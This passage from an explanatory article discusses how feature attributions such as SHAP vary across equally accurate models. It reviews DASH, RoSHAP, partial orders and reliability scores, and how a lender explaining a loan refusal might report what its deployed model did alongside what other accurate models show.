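2β_1 × (Cov(y, x_1) − β_2 × Cov(x_1, x_2)).

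| Correlation between the features | Reliance on feature 1 in the best model | Range over the Rashomon set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.55 to 2.45 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.55 to 4.35 |

Feature 2 has the same ranges. At a correlation of 0.9, the model with coefficients 1.5 and 0.5 has a reliance of 4.35 on feature 1 and 0.55 on feature 2. The two ranges alone don't rule out a good model with a reliance of only 0.55 on both features, but the cloud shows that no such model exists.

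The amount of computation needed depends on the model class. For sparse additive models, which add up a separate function for each of a few features, *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) finds the lower end of the range by linear programming, a fast standard technique. The upper end is harder to find, and linear programming can't do it. Fisher and colleagues provide procedures for linear and kernel models but leave neural networks as an open problem.

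Researchers can rarely check every model. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, note that ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10^20 decision trees of depth four. So researchers usually sample the Rashomon set, often by modifying a reference model instead of training new ones. A sample can miss the extremes, so its range of attributions is at most as wide as the full set's. For example, even if every sampled model relies on sex, there may still be an accurate model that doesn't.

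### Comparisons on which all models agree

Laberge and colleagues proposed partial orders for Rashomon sets in 2023. Their method takes the attributions from every good model and checks, for each pair of features, whether all the models rank the two in the same order. Twenty features make just 190 pairs, so nearly all the computation goes into finding and explaining the models.

Requiring unanimity guarantees a consistent result. If every model ranks debt above savings and savings above age, then every model also ranks debt above age. Majority votes can be inconsistent. Suppose three models rank the features in these orders: debt, income, savings; income, savings, debt; and savings, debt, income. Two of the three models rank debt above income, two rank income above savings, and two rank savings above debt, so no single ranking agrees with all three majorities.

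A partial order also avoids the conflict behind the attribution impossibility theorem, because it doesn't try to rank every pair of features. However, a single unusual model can remove a comparison. Widening the margin of error admits more models, so it can never add comparisons, and a very wide margin may leave none. Sampling can leave too many comparisons, because the models in a small sample may all agree on a comparison even if other models in the full Rashomon set don't.

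### Averages and distributions

Caraker and colleagues, who argue that boosted trees favour whichever correlated feature they split on first, average SHAP values over independently trained models. Their procedure, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), has five stages:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree can use only 10% to 50% of the columns, which forces the models to rely on different members of a correlated group.
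2. Keep the models whose validation scores are close to the best, within 5% on the real datasets.
3. Select up to 30 of these, starting with the most accurate and repeatedly adding the model whose use of features differs most from those already selected.
4. Explain each selected model with interventional TreeSHAP and average the attributions for every row and feature.
5. Measure how much the attributions vary between the models.

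On the breast cancer data, the average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.376 for the best single model and 0.925 for DASH. Simpler methods scored almost as high as DASH, with 0.862 for averaging over 30 models that differed only in their random seeds, 0.919 for picking models at random after stage 2, and 0.922 for a single random forest. Most of the gain therefore came from using many independently built trees or models, and the careful selection in stage 3 added very little.

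On the superconductor data, DASH (0.964) was less stable than random selection (0.968) and taking the most accurate models (0.976), but more stable than seed averaging (0.924). It also scored higher than seed averaging, 0.887 to 0.857, in simulated data with curves, interactions and a correlation of 0.9. In the linear simulations, DASH and seed averaging were about equally stable.

In a simulation, one run of DASH took 140 seconds, about 3.2 times as long as tuning 30 models and explaining the best one. Seed averaging took 234 seconds because it explained all 30 of its models, while DASH usually selected about 12 to explain.

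A more stable average isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Limiting the columns in stage 1 spreads credit by design, since a tree that can't use feature A has to use a correlated feature B. B will therefore receive some of the credit even if only A affects the outcome. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the even division within correlated groups partly reflects how they designed DASH.

To preserve some of the disagreement, stage 5 divides the standard deviation of each feature's importance across models by its average importance. For the lender's applicant, this ratio is 0.52 for income, 0.32 for savings, 0.23 for debt and 0 for age, which correctly singles out income. But a high ratio can also mean that a feature hardly matters. In the simulations, the ratio's rank correlation with true importance was about −0.99. Caraker and colleagues therefore plot the ratio against importance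 and treat features high on both as likely members of a correlated group.

Other methods report or summarise a whole distribution. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, retrain a model on many bootstrap samples, which are rows drawn with replacement from the original data. In each run they compute SHAP values for the rows left out and add up each feature's absolute attributions. A feature's score is then

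(share of runs with a nonzero total) × m² / s,

where m is the median of the nonzero totals and s is the standard deviation of all the totals. The score favours features that contribute often, strongly and steadily.

They tested this on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, of which only ten were related to the outcome. In a single run, the strongest of the ten had an importance of zero and ranked 669th. With 1,000 runs, eight of the ten were in the top 12. Eight were also in the top 12 with only ten runs, so the method need not take much computation. But it doesn't filter the models by accuracy, and all the runs use one model class. The distribution therefore describes a training procedure rather than a Rashomon set.

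The Rashomon Importance Distribution, which Donnelly and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the Rashomon set for each of many bootstrap samples and merges the importances from all those models into one distribution per feature. The distribution reflects both the choice of model and the chance variation in the data. This method takes the most computation of those described here because it needs a new Rashomon set for every sample.

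### A score for one explanation

These summaries can be too detailed for someone who only needs to know whether a particular explanation is safe to report. Thackshanaramana, whose experiments found large differences between tree models and linear ones, proposes the Explanation Reliability Score for this purpose. It takes k models that predict the same label for a case and averages the rank correlation of their attributions over all pairs:

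R = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ ρ_ij, summed over all pairs i < j.

For the lender's applicant, models A and C rank the features in the same order, so their correlation is 1. Model B has a correlation of 0.4 with each of them, and R is 0.6. Thackshanaramana recommends reporting an explanation confidently when R is above 0.7, treating it as tentative when R is between 0.5 and 0.7, and not treating any single explanation as definitive when R is below 0.5. The applicant's explanation would therefore be tentative.

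To test the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and checked whether a fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7, but in only 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. The score therefore helps predict whether another model will agree. But the test didn't hold out any datasets, and the thresholds came from the same datasets as the test, so the two percentages could be closer on new data.

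The score also depends on which models are included. If four tree models have correlations of 0.9 with each other and 0.2 with a linear model, the score is 0.62. Adding three more tree models like the first four raises it to 0.725, which counts as reliable, although the linear model's correlation with the tree models is still 0.2. Listing the models and the correlation between each pair prevents readers from mistaking the higher score for wider agreement.

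The score requires no extra training if a developer computes it while choosing between candidate models. A lender that has trained only one model would first have to train others.

### The model that made the decision

The main objection to combining explanations is that an average doesn't describe any deployed model. Suppose the lender uses model B, in which income accounts for 11 of the 20 points, and refuses the applicant. An explanation based on the average would give debt as the main reason, which is false for model B.

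Günther and colleagues point to Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which entitles people affected by certain decisions to an explanation of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements. An explanation averaged over models that the lender never used would be a poor answer to such a request.

The objection would not apply if the lender deployed a model that averages the predictions of A, B and C. Marginal SHAP values for an average of several models equal the average of their separate SHAP values, provided that the background data and output scale are the same. The average in the lender's table is therefore the exact explanation of this combined model. To deploy it, the lender would have to run and maintain three models, or up to 30 with DASH.

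Defenders of multi-model explanations can reply that the choice of model B was arbitrary. The lender could equally well have used A or C, and then the main reason would have been debt. The explanation of model B is accurate, but on its own it makes income look like a more settled reason than it is. The lender should disclose that equally accurate models gave a different main reason.

The models may also disagree about the decision itself. Fisher and colleagues note that their approach can give the range of risks that well-performing models assign to one person. If some of those models would have approved the loan, the applicant would probably care more about that than about the order of the reasons.

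The objection and the reply are compatible because they answer different questions:

| Question | What to explain |
|---|---|
| Why did this model refuse the applicant? | the deployed model alone |
| Would another accurate model give the same main reason? | each accurate model's explanation for this applicant |
| Can any accurate model do without the applicant's sex? | the lower end of the range over the Rashomon set |
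| Which features are likely to lead after retraining? | the average and spread over retrained models |

An applicant who wants to reapply has to satisfy model B, whatever A and C would have decided, so B's explanation should come first. The lender can then report the disagreement separately. Caraker and colleagues recommend a similar separation for banks. They treat DASH as an audit of the deployed model, not a replacement for it, and suggest recording the deployed model's ranking next to the average. If correlated features keep swapping ranks, the bank should report them as a group instead of ranking them individually.

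### What a report should state

Two proposals from 2026 cover much of what readers need to know about a single model's explanation. The first is the explanation card, which Günther and colleagues designed to state what a reader may conclude. Their example card explains a loan refusal by a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as the applicant saves more than that amount and doesn't open a checking account, but other changes, such as a new job, could alter the decision.

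The SHAP card is for a doctor checking a prediction of heart disease. It plots the SHAP values of age for the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. It also has two lines showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when each patient's age is varied in the model. If the lines are far apart, the doctor can't use the SHAP plot to tell how age affects the prediction. In one of the researchers' examples, the SHAP values rose with age among similar patients, but raising the patient's own age lowered the predicted risk.

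The second proposal is a ten-item checklist by Sarpong and Commey. Three items define the question: the model and its output, the features, and the background data. Four describe how the attributions are computed: the value function, the sampling strategy, the axioms the method satisfies, and the approximation error with any random seeds. The last three cover the evidence: a check that the attributions change when the model's weights are randomised, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known problems that apply.

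Their credit model example uses interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows from the training data. Under "approximation", they write that there is no sampling error. That is true of the algorithm, but if the training data has more than 1,000 rows, a different sample could still change the attributions.

The checklist also has no item for other accurate models. Sarpong and Commey list uncertainty from training as an open problem, and their item on seeds concerns the explanation method. The explanation cards likewise describe one model. If a report presents attributions as more than a description of that model, it also needs to state how the attributions from other accurate models compare. The comparison should use the same output, features, value function and background for each model, as Sarpong and Commey recommend for comparing explanation methods.

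For the refused applicant, the lender's record could contain these entries:

- Model: B, boosted trees, with its training data, settings, training seed and test accuracy.
- Output: the probability of default, not the log-odds.
- Algorithm: interventional TreeSHAP, with the software version.
- Background: 1,000 rows drawn at random from all of last year's applicants, with the seed.
- Attributions: income +11, debt +5, savings +3 and age +1 percentage points, with the same order for five other background samples.
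- Other models: A and C, equally accurate on the same test data and explained with the same background rows. Both rank debt first and income third, and all three models rank age last.

A record for LIME would list the training table, bins, kernel width, number of new rows and sampling seed in place of the background entry.
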